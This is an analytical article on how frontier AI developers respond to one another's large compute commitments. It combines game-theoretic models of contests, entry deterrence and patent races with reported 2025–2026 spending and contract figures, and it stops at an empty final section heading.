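# How frontier AI developers respond to one another's large commitments

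## Who is racing, and what counts as a commitment

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable. In late 2026 these developers are a few large American companies and several Chinese ones with far fewer resources. They compete for customers, researchers, and the chips, buildings and electricity their models need. Each watches the others when deciding how much to spend, how much safety work to do and when to release a model.

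Labs promise much of their spending in advance. For example, a lab may sign a lease on an unbuilt data centre or agree to buy a minimum amount of computing over ten years. Such a step is a commitment if it is public or contractual, costly to reverse and visible to rivals. Its influence on rivals depends on how firmly it binds the lab and how much of it they can see.

### The companies

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buy most of their compute, the computing capacity that labs use to train models, run them for customers and do research. OpenAI spreads its orders widely, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나*, a Korean survey of the companies' plans. It rents from Microsoft, Amazon and the cloud company CoreWeave, is expanding its Stargate data-centre programme, and is developing its own chip with the chipmaker Broadcom. Anthropic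 relies more on long contracts.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own much of the computing infrastructure they use. Google trains the Gemini models and designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Meta is building large data centres in Louisiana, Texas and Indiana. SpaceX owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Microsoft and Amazon run clouds that rent computing power to other companies, including labs whose products compete with their own. Chinese labs such as DeepSeek have far less computing power than any of these companies, so they are less able to match a large order.

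Several companies supply their competitors. Google is one of Anthropic's largest suppliers as well as its competitor, and SpaceX rents Nvidia chips to Anthropic while xAI trains Grok. When Anthropic expands, Google therefore collects more revenue but faces a stronger competitor. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

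The race also involves more than two companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Use of frontier models scored about 1,150, the same as a market of roughly nine equal firms. That figure describes usage, and fewer than nine companies can afford to train the most advanced models.

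### Why labs order compute early

Training gets a growing share of attention because the compute it uses is rising so fast. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, which uses a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. But labs also need compute to serve customers and run experiments. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

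Labs cannot get this capacity at short notice in the quantities they want. By Akimitsu's figures, a single firm does close to 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and three firms make essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory, so a late buyer cannot simply turn to another supplier. Buildings and power also take time. According to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and some of its power and facility agreements run for 20 years. If training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, a lab ordering that far ahead has to plan for models that take between four and nine times as much computation as today's.

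A developer that orders too little compute in advance can end up paying more for it later. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to that compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic did not publish the premium per unit, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the loss it would have avoided by ordering earlier.

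### How firmly a commitment binds

Spending guidance is the easiest form of commitment to reverse. Alphabet, Google's parent, told investors to expect up to $205 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 (spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply), and Meta told them to expect up to $145 billion. Suppliers cannot sue over a forecast, and a company can lower it at the next quarterly results. The consequences depend on how investors and rivals interpret the change.

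Announced projects are a little more binding, because partners, local governments and lenders start to act on them. When Anthropic announced an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom, the headline gave the amount of compute as "multiple gigawatts" but did not mention a payment. OpenAI has contracts for parts of the $856 billion it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure by 2030, and work has begun on a one-gigawatt site in Michigan, but the total is still only a plan.

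A signed lease that has not yet begun is a legal obligation, though rent normally starts only when the landlord hands the capacity over. 정 puts these leases at $355.7 billion for Meta at the end of September 2026 and $85.2 billion for Alphabet at the end of June. Anthropic's were $321.4 billion at the end of June. Some of these obligations can end without any action by the tenant. For example, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its own facility.

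Minimum-purchase contracts are more binding, because the buyer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Only money already spent is harder to undo, and even then the asset keeps some value. SpaceX cannot get back what it paid for its Nvidia chips, but it rents them to a competitor. A company may therefore still be free to leave the race after spending money on it that it cannot recover.

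Anthropic's agreements cover most of this range. The company filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2. The amounts below for the three cloud providers are the amended ones, taken from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Most of the cancellation terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), and the Broadcom amount comes from 정.

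| Supplier | Amount | Period | How the agreement can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches it and fails to remedy the breach |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to remedy the breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | For an unremedied breach, or block by block for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
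| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of leased equipment | Five-year leases | Hard to end early, with some exceptions |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts that Anthropic can postpone rent on the Broadcom leases by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes instead. The notes carry 9% interest that accumulates on the principal, so postponing payment increases what Anthropic owes.

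Headline amounts can overstate commitments. Most of the $120.5 billion in the SpaceX row is optional for both sides, because either company can be out of both agreements by the end of May 2027. Payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, and six months at that rate come to less than $19 billion. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total purchase commitments and leases, about $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or is open to termination, according to Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the amendment. A further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 is an estimate that Anthropic left out of its table of obligations.

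The remaining commitments are still very firm, and they give the company that signed them a new reason to keep expanding. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's statement that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. Anthropic also has some cushion, with $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments against $69.8 billion due in the year after September 2026.

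### Best replies

Game theory provides terms for describing a rival's next move. In this example, two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hold their compute orders steady or expand them. The payoffs are invented and given in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B holds | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **A expands** | 9, 4 | 7, 7 |

A player's best reply is the choice that earns it the most, given what the others choose. If B holds, A earns 10 by holding and 9 by expanding, so A's best reply is to hold. If B expands, A earns 4 by holding and 7 by expanding, so A's best reply is to expand. The same numbers apply to B when the roles are reversed.

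A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This table has two equilibria, one in which both labs hold and earn 10 each, and one in which both expand and earn 7 each. Both labs would prefer to hold, but once both have expanded, if only one went back to holding, its earnings would drop from 7 to 4.

Orders in this table are strategic complements, meaning that a rival's increase makes a player want to do more. Two changes to the payoffs would make them strategic substitutes, where a rival's increase makes a player want to do less. A lab that expands alone would earn 11, because it wins customers from the other, and two labs that both expand would earn only 3 each, because they have built too much for the same market. The best reply to a rival that holds would then be to expand (11 against 10), and the best reply to a rival that expands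 would be to hold (4 against 3). In equilibrium, exactly one lab expands. Each wants to be that lab, so both have a reason to commit first and to make the commitment hard to undo.

The payoffs need not be profits. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, states on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A company that puts a high value on avoiding accidents has different payoffs, and possibly a different best reply, from one that values only revenue.

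### More than two players

With seven or more labs racing, one lab's response to a rival affects all the others, unlike in a two-lab race, where each knows whom the other is responding to. Suppose Meta orders more chips to catch up with Google. If the firm that packages them is already at capacity, Meta's order leaves fewer for OpenAI or Anthropic to buy. They may respond with earlier and larger orders of their own, even though Meta was not responding to either of them.

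Restraint also becomes easier to leave to others as the number of labs grows. Suppose a lab gives up 3 by holding back, and every lab, itself included, gains 2, say because the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry falls. The total benefit is 4 with two labs and 14 with seven, so the case for restraint grows with the number of labs. But a lab deciding on its own still gives up 3 to gain 2, however many others there are. If all seven held back, each would be ahead by 11.

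Anthropic's public position in October 2026 somewhat resembles this structure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but that most other measures for pacing development (holding back so that safety work can keep up) had to apply across the industry. That is one commentator's reading, and it fits two different games. A lab with the payoffs in the table above would sincerely hold if it were sure the others would, but a lab that gains by expanding whatever the others do could take the same public position without giving anything up.

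### What rivals can see

Before October, Anthropic's largest agreements were public only as part of its suppliers' totals, such as Google's cloud backlog, while smaller ones appeared in the other party's filings. Cape Fear Advisors used such filings in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* to trace a SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month and a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by TeraWulf. Anthropic's prospectus then disclosed the amounts and many of the exit terms to every competitor. Even so, press totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $567 billion to $895.4 billion within about a week, partly because reporters added up different layers of contracts and partly because Anthropic left its own total blank until it amended the prospectus.

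Anthropic also blacked out the price per unit of chips and the capacity milestones that release Amazon's financing, so a rival can see how many dollars Anthropic has promised but not how much compute they buy. The suppliers know more because Google, Amazon and Microsoft each see their own deliveries to Anthropic. Anthropic listed as a risk that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its needs and use that insight in their own strategies.

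Competitors can buy access to a released model and test it, but they can't test an unreleased one, so a lab may be several months further along than its products suggest. Estimates of training compute help less than they once did, because about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest figure there, about 940 septillion calculations, and the seven models with the highest figures all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic may be absent from that group more because data is missing than because its models are smaller.

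The split of compute is even harder to observe. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 became public almost four months after that half ended, and they are of little help in predicting how the company will use capacity that arrives in 2028. A competitor reading the contracts cannot tell whether the new chips will serve customers or train a successor to Claude. It might respond with lower prices in the first case and a larger training run in the second, but it has to place its own order before it finds out.

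## How one developer's commitment changes its rivals' best reply

A firm may want to sign a long contract even though it will then be less free to cut back. A rival that knows the firm cannot retreat has to plan around the commitment, and the rival's new best reply may leave the firm better off than if it had stayed flexible. But the commitment can also lead the rival to compete more aggressively, leaving the firm worse off.

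### Capacity that keeps a rival out

The classic example is a plant too large for its owner's current needs. Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established firms deter entry when they have enough capacity to make a newcomer unprofitable, even if some of it sits idle until someone enters. Capacity such as a data centre deters entry partly because a firm can't reverse the decision once it has built it, whereas it can drop a threat to cut prices at no cost.

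Suppose an established lab sells computing services and another company is considering entering the market. The price is 120 minus the total number of units the two companies sell. A unit of capacity costs 30 to build and nothing to run, and entering costs the newcomer a further 500. If both choose their quantities at the same time, each sells 30 units at a price of 60 and earns 900, so the newcomer enters and keeps 400 after the entry cost. If the established lab instead builds 46 units first, the newcomer's best quantity falls to 22 units, which would earn it 484. That is less than the cost of entry, so it stays out, and the lab sells its 46 units at a price of 74 and earns 2,024.

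A much bigger plant would add little to the threat. If the newcomer entered anyway, the lab would run at most 50 units, because beyond that point it would lose more from the lower price than it gained from the extra sales. The newcomer could therefore ignore 30 units of an 80-unit plant. Spence's idle capacity has the same problem. According to AUEB's *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes, Spence's equilibrium was not subgame-perfect, meaning that it relied on a threat the established firm would not carry out after entry. Dixit's *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1979), an early version of a 1980 article, focused instead on how decisions made before entry shape the newcomer's expectations of what will follow. On this account, capacity deters entry only to the extent that its owner would use it.

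Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon resemble the plant in the example. Anthropic owes the minimum payments whether or not it uses the compute, so using it costs little extra, and Anthropic has reason to do so even at prices that would not have justified buying the compute. The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave, so the effect is much weaker for them.

Deterrence poorly describes the frontier race as a whole, though. Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX have already entered, and much of what they spent is unrecoverable even if they leave. Keeping newcomers out also benefits every established lab, so each would like another to pay for it. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that this free-rider problem can overturn the usual argument that established firms will outspend an entrant to protect their position.

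### Rivals that are already in the market

A commitment can change how much a rival produces even when the rival is certain to stay in the market. In the example above, suppose entry costs nothing, so the second company always enters. If the first lab builds capacity for 45 units in advance instead of 30, the second company cuts its quantity from 30 to 22.5, and the first lab's profit rises from 900 to 1,012.5. The extra capacity raises profit because the quantities are strategic substitutes.

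The advice reverses with complements. *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984) sorts the cases by type of competition and investment. Ellison's lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, define an investment as "tough" if it lowers the rival's profit and "soft" if it raises that profit. The table shows whether a firm facing an established rival should invest more or less than it would if the rival could not see the investment.

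| | Investment makes the firm tough | Investment makes the firm soft |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategic substitutes** | More ("top dog") | Less ("lean and hungry look") |
| **Strategic complements** | Less ("puppy dog") | More ("fat cat") |

A data centre that lowers the cost of serving each customer makes a lab a tougher competitor. If the labs compete mainly on price, a cut by one makes the others want to cut too, so the lab's lower costs lead to a price war, and it might have done better to build a smaller data centre. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed why a firm might deliberately under-invest in this way in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983, final version 1985). They noted that earlier studies had emphasised excess capacity because those studies looked at the total profits of potential entrants, whereas an established competitor's response depends on its marginal profit, the gain from doing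 a little more.

So a data centre that makes sense for discouraging a start-up can be a mistake against Google. The right choice also depends on what the labs are competing for. If they sell similar services at posted prices, the puppy dog strategy is the better guide. If most of the reward goes to whichever lab gets furthest ahead, the competition is closer to a contest, in which players spend to raise their chance of winning a prize and losers don't recover what they spent.

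### The reply in a contest

In the simplest contest, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let V be the value of the prize, X the combined spending of the lab's rivals and x its own spending. Its expected profit is Vx/(x + X) − x. The lab should spend until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar. An extra dollar raises them by VX/(x + X)², so the lab stops where (x + X)² = VX. Its best reply is therefore

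x = √(VX) − X

as long as X is smaller than V. If the rivals together spend V or more, the lab does best to spend nothing.

With two labs and a prize of 100, the formula gives these replies:

| Rival's spending | Best reply | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A lab's best reply rises with its rival's spending until that spending reaches a quarter of the prize's value, then falls. A lab facing a small rival is likely to win and has a lot to protect, so it responds to an increase by spending more. Against a large rival, each dollar improves its odds only slightly, so it cuts back. A very large commitment can therefore deter a rival, but driving it out entirely takes 100, the full value of the prize, which leaves no net gain.

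Two equal labs that choose at the same time each spend 25. The best-reply curve peaks there, so a small change in one lab's spending has almost no effect on the other's. If one lab commits to 36, the other cuts only to 24, and the first lab's expected profit drops from 25 to 24. *Commitment in symmetric contests* (Possajennikov, 2009) proves for a wider class of such contests that commitment does not increase a player's payoff with two equal players.

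Committing first can benefit a lab when it and its rival are unequal. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows that the favourite commits to more effort than it would choose without commitment, and the underdog to less. Suppose lab A values the prize at 150 and lab B at 100. If they choose simultaneously, A spends 36 and B spends 24. If A commits first, it does best by spending about 56, and B cuts its spending to 19. If B commits first, it does best by spending about 17, and A cuts its spending to 33. B's expected profit then rises slightly, from 16 to 16.7, while A's rises from 54 to 66.7. A weaker lab may therefore have a selfish reason to announce a modest budget.

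Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved partly as this theory predicts. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports that favourites who moved first overcommitted, and that underdogs often chose the best reply to the favourite's move. The players spent significantly more, relative to the value of the prize, when one of them could commit.

### Three labs

With three equal labs and a prize of 100, each lab spends 22.2 in equilibrium and expects a profit of 11.1. Suppose one lab commits to spending 32 before the others choose. Each of the other two applies the same formula, with X equal to 32 plus the other uncommitted lab's spending, and both spend about 20.1. The committed lab's expected profit rises to 12.3, and each of the others' falls to 7.7. The committed lab's best commitment would be 37.5, which would earn it an expected profit of 12.5 and reduce the others' spending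 to 18.75 each.

Committing raises a lab's payoff here, unlike with two equal labs, because each of the three starts out facing combined rival spending of 44.4. That is well past a quarter of the prize, the point beyond which a lab's best reply to more rival spending is to spend less. Possajennikov proved that committing raises a player's payoff in symmetric contests with more than two players. Under Dixit's looser condition, any one player will overcommit if none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite, which plausibly describes the frontier labs in late 2026.

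The simple model therefore predicts that when one of several labs makes a large commitment, its rivals will cut their spending. Here the first lab adds 9.8 and the other two cut a combined 4.3, so total spending still rises from 66.7 to 72.2. This means a growing industry total is not evidence that rivals are matching one another.

### What can make rivals match

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a 2024 Sequoia Capital essay by the investor David Cahn, is an early statement of the opposite view. Cahn describes Microsoft, Amazon and Google as caught in a cycle in which every escalation by one gives another a motive to keep up. On this view, rivalry explains the speed of construction better than optimism does. Cahn imagines a company that controls all of AI and is certain the technology will be as important as the internet. He argues that even this company would take its time, waiting for revenue,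 seeing how liquid cooling performs and putting its data centres near good power and fibre connections. It would not lock in several years of spending at once, because models and chips change and data centres have to change with them.

The contest formula supports only the first half of this argument. When rivals spend almost nothing, a lab can win with a tiny outlay, so most of its spending is a response to competition. (This overstates the effect, since even a monopolist would need some data centres.) But three companies of similar size would already be on the falling part of the curve, where the best reply to a rival's escalation is to cut back a little. The formula would need a further assumption to predict matching, and several are plausible.

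A commitment may also lead rivals to raise their estimate of the prize. In the example with three labs, everyone knew the prize was 100. Real labs have to guess, and a competitor's large order suggests that it expects a lot from AI. If a commitment of 32 persuades the other two labs that the prize is 150, they each raise their spending to about 34. A much smaller increase in their estimate would be enough to keep them from cutting their spending. If they believe the prize is about 108, they each stay at 22.2, and if they believe it is 144, they each match the 32.

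How much rivals should infer about the prize from a commitment of 32 depends on why they think the lab made it. In an ordinary equilibrium each lab spends 22.2% of the prize, so a rival that took the commitment for an ordinary choice would infer a prize of 144. A lab that moves first to make others spend less commits 37.5% of the prize. A rival that suspected this motive would infer a prize of only about 85 and cut its own spending to 16. The committing lab loses profit if its rivals overestimate the prize. If the prize is really 100 and they believe it is 150, its expected profit falls from 12.3 to about 0.3. Rivals therefore have some reason to trust the signal, although a lab may also be trying to impress investors or customers.

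Developers may also reason in a circle. Cahn writes that "with more commitment comes more confidence". If Amazon expands mainly because Microsoft did, Amazon's order contains little new information about the value of AI. If each company then treats the other's orders as independent confirmation of its own judgement, both could become steadily more confident without learning anything about demand.

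Scarcity is another reason to match a rival's commitment, and it affects the timing of orders more than their total. Suppose the other two labs each planned to spend 11 in each of the next two years. If the first lab's commitment takes most of next year's chips or grid connections, they have to buy now. The contest may still lead each to cut its two-year total from 22 to 20, but its orders this year jump from 11 to 20. Someone who saw only this year's orders would think the labs were expanding, when they had actually cut their total spending. Cahn's essay makes the same point about land, power and labour, which someone else will acquire if a company waits. Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 show that a lab that waits can end up paying more even if it can still buy.

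A lab may also fear that it will soon be too small to compete. In the simple contest, even a little spending gives a lab some chance of winning, but a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute may have no chance of leading. Suppose that a lab facing one rival must spend at least half as much as that rival to stay in the running. With a prize of 100, this minimum exceeds what the lab would otherwise spend once the rival spends more than about 44. If the rival then goes from 49 to 64, the lab raises its own spending from 24.5 to 32, whereas under the simple formula it would cut its spending from 21 to 16. Once the rival spends more than 66.7, the lab drops out.

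In writing published by Sequoia Capital, Cahn describes smaller companies as desperate to build before the largest ones buy up the power, generators and cooling systems. He also suggests that only companies able to survive big write-offs can afford to take part, and that overbuilding may be rational as a defence. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if competing requires a minimum scale. Smaller labs then spend more as the leaders grow, until the leaders reach a size at which the smaller labs give up. A leader that knows that size has a reason to build past it.

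The cloud companies also have existing businesses to protect. Cahn put the cloud market at $250 billion a year and argued that these companies see AI as a threat as well as an opportunity. If a lab would gain 100 by winning and lose 50 of its current profits by failing, it spends as if the prize were 150. Fear of loss explains high spending better than it explains matching a rival's commitment, because three labs in this position would spend 33.3 each before anyone made a commitment. A rival's announcement raises that figure only if it makes the potential loss look larger or more likely.

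Investors could lead labs to match a rival's spending even if the labs' own judgement favoured cutting back. Suppose investors lower a lab's valuation by 25 cents for every dollar it spends below the rival that committed to 32. Cutting a dollar of spending then saves the lab only 75 cents, and in the example with three labs, the other two spend about 29 each instead of 20. But investors can also punish a company for spending too much, which makes it cut back further. Whether investors raise or lower spending depends on how share prices and financing terms respond, which game theory alone cannot determine.

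Cahn's escalation is therefore possible, but it does not follow from rivalry alone. Cahn names several of the other conditions it requires, particularly scarcity and the threat to existing businesses, but does not measure how far any company changed its plans because of a rival. The essay is therefore best read as a hypothesis from an investor with a good view of the industry. It is also about cloud companies, which can rent out data centres they turn out not to need. A lab that rents compute under a minimum-purchase contract may find it harder to rent out its excess, and could lose more relative to its size if it guesses wrong.

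### When a laggard gives up

In the contests above, each player chooses its spending once. Real labs can see some of each other's progress and revise their plans, so a lab that falls behind has to decide whether to continue. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s as a race for a patent.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can keep a rival from entering a race. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its accumulated experience. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both kept going until the discovery would both lose money. If both start, the leader is the first to reach the point at which continuing is worthwhile whatever the other does. From then on the leader will never quit, so the follower has to. The follower foresees this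 and never enters, even though it might have been lucky and made the discovery first.

A similar result holds when firms take turns and choose how far to advance at each turn. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If competition affects the winner, it does so only at the first stage. Vickers explains in his thesis that whether a player is far enough ahead to make a rival give up depends on each player's distance from the finishing line, how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficiently it turns spending into progress. A lab with a weaker model could be "ahead" in this sense if its chips were much cheaper or it had more to gain from winning.

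These results suggest another reason to make a large commitment early. If the commitment gives a lab an advantage that rivals cannot reverse, they may drop out, and the lab can then slow down. In Harris and Vickers's model, when neither player is yet far enough ahead to make the other give up, the one that moves first immediately jumps to a position that does, provided the prize is worth pursuing at all. But a financial commitment can make rivals give up only if it reliably produces progress, and the results of AI research are uncertain.

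The chance of becoming the favourite partway through can keep a follower in the race. In the second model of Fudenberg and colleagues, research has two stages, and a follower that completes the first stage before the leader can get so far ahead that the leader quits. This gives the follower a reason to continue, as long as it did not start too far behind. A chance of getting lucky only at the very end would not be enough. A breakthrough can also become less valuable over time, because a leader with enough experience in the first stage will carry on even after the follower overtakes it.

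In AI, the first stage could be finding a new training method. A lab that found one might overtake a competitor with far more compute, at least until the competitor copied the method. If progress came mainly from adding compute to known methods, overtaking would be harder and a large lead in chips would discourage rivals more.

The follower can also catch up because the leader cannot see its current move. In the third model, each firm knows only what its rival did up to the previous period. A firm can advance one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 20, and the leader has one step to go while the follower has two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total progress wins, and a tie gives each an even chance.

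The leader would like to take its last step cheaply, but if it were certain to do so, the follower would sprint and force a tie, and if it were certain to sprint, the follower would give up and the leader would waste money. In equilibrium, both therefore choose at random. The leader sprints 60% of the time, while the follower sprints 30% of the time and otherwise drops out. The follower wins in only 6% of cases and on average gains nothing by trying, whereas the leader's position is worth 80. Two firms tied with one step each to go would both sprint, and their positions would be worth 30 each. A follower two or more steps behind drops out at once.

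The sooner developers can see a rival's work, the smaller the gap at which a follower gives up trying to catch up. As the delay approaches zero, the result returns to that of the first model, in which the slightest lead is decisive. The frontier labs are some way from that limit because they cannot see one another's unreleased models. A lab that looks several months behind may therefore stay in the race because it hopes to surprise the leader, or because it doesn't know how large the gap is.

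Laggards may also reduce their effort without giving up completely. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers 1987) models a race in which research is uncertain and firms respond to each other along the way. In its main model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. In a tug-of-war version in Vickers's thesis, the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead wins the prize. Once one firm has a lead, both cut their efforts sharply, though neither stops until somebody wins. A commitment that opens up a large gap would thus slow both the leader and its rivals, while one that closes a gap would speed both up. In the one-off contest, by contrast, only the size of the spending mattered, not who was ahead.

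A patent race ends when one firm wins, but the labs compete over one generation of models after another. Vickers also studied a sequence of races in which winning one changes the incentives in the next. When firms competed fiercely in selling the product, one firm tended to become increasingly dominant, because the leader had more to gain from staying ahead than the follower had from catching up. When competition was milder, the leader could change repeatedly. If the same holds for AI, a price war among the labs would make a laggard more likely to stay behind.

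The patent models leave out accidents that hurt every firm, and they assume research is expensive for the firm doing it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, change both assumptions. In their model, getting too far ahead of safety work exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits, and developing faster has no direct cost. In the equilibrium where firms hold back, the leader may pause while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Whether a lagging firm is discouraged therefore depends on whether it has to pay for research in a race it expects to lose.

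## What rivals did after large spending announcements

In theory, a rival can respond to a large commitment by spending more or by cutting back. Almost every large developer spent more in 2025 and again in 2026. They may have been matching one another, but spending would also have risen if AI had become more valuable. In the contest with three labs, each lab spends a fixed share of the prize, so if they all come to value the prize 60% more, they all spend 60% more without responding to one another.

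### Stargate, DeepSeek and the guidance of 2025

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Three days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's capital expenditure would reach $60 billion to $65 billion that year, up from about $39 billion in 2024. Alphabet followed on February 4 with a forecast of about $75 billion, and Amazon on February 6 with about $100 billion.

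The reporting calendar explains most of this sequence, although the dates suggest a chain of replies. Large American companies usually give their spending plans for the year alongside their results in late January and early February, whatever their rivals have done. Microsoft announced about $80 billion of spending for its fiscal year on January 3, before Stargate. Meta could hardly have planned and approved another $20 billion of data centres in the three days after Stargate was announced, though it could have brought its own announcement forward.

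The Chinese lab DeepSeek provided a better test the same week. On January 20 it released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several benchmarks. DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier research. Investors worried that labs would need far fewer chips, and on January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value. Yet Meta kept its spending guidance two days later, and Alphabet and Amazon announced their increases the following week.

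Rivalry could explain why nobody cut spending. DeepSeek published its methods, so every lab could use them. If every lab gets twice as much from each dollar, each lab's share of the total stays the same, and so does its best response to rivals' spending in the simple contest. Demand could also explain it, because people use more of a service when it gets cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described this pattern a year later, with usage growing faster than the cost of compute was falling, so total spending kept rising.

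Alphabet raised its 2025 guidance twice more, to about $85 billion in July and to between $91 billion and $93 billion in October. It attributed the July increase to demand for its cloud services. Some demand for Google's computing came from competitors. Six days before the October increase, Anthropic announced an agreement to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. So one developer's commitment can raise a rival's spending because the rival has to build what the developer ordered.

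### The February 2026 round

Quartz's *The AI arms race is set to top $650 billion this year* (2026) put the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google at about $650 billion, up from about $400 billion in 2025 and $240 billion in 2024. The table compares the company figures in heise's *AI arms race*, which are maximums, with the guidance in late October, in billions of dollars.

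| Company | February 2026 | Late October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | +10% |
| Alphabet | 185 | 205 | +11% |
| Meta | 135 | 145 | +7% |
| Microsoft | About 105 | 170 | Probably different periods |

Amazon may not have been trying to outdo its rivals, even though it reported last in February and gave the highest figure. It had spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), so its plan was an increase of 56%, while the top of Alphabet's range was about double its 2025 spending. Amazon's total also includes robots and satellites, which have little to do with the AI race.

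Between February and October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their guidance by similar percentages. A shared rise in costs could explain the similar increases. The companies' purchases were creating bottlenecks and pushing up memory prices, heise noted. A company that pays more for the same servers has to raise its guidance even if it builds nothing extra. Rivals would then be affecting one another through the price of parts, without deciding to match one another.

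Contracts for later years grew far more than the 2026 guidance. Alphabet's contractual commitments passed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Meta's passed $800 billion, and the combined total for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle passed $3 trillion. The companies count different things, including consumer devices at Meta and content licences at Amazon and Alphabet, so their totals are only roughly comparable.

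These totals also overlap with the labs' commitments. When Anthropic orders computing from Google, Google has to buy chips and power to provide it. Amazon (2026) listed new cloud agreements with Meta and OpenAI in its third-quarter results. Anyone who adds the labs' commitments to the cloud companies' spending therefore counts some of the same data centres twice, and may mistake a supplier filling an order for a competitor responding to a rival.

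### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

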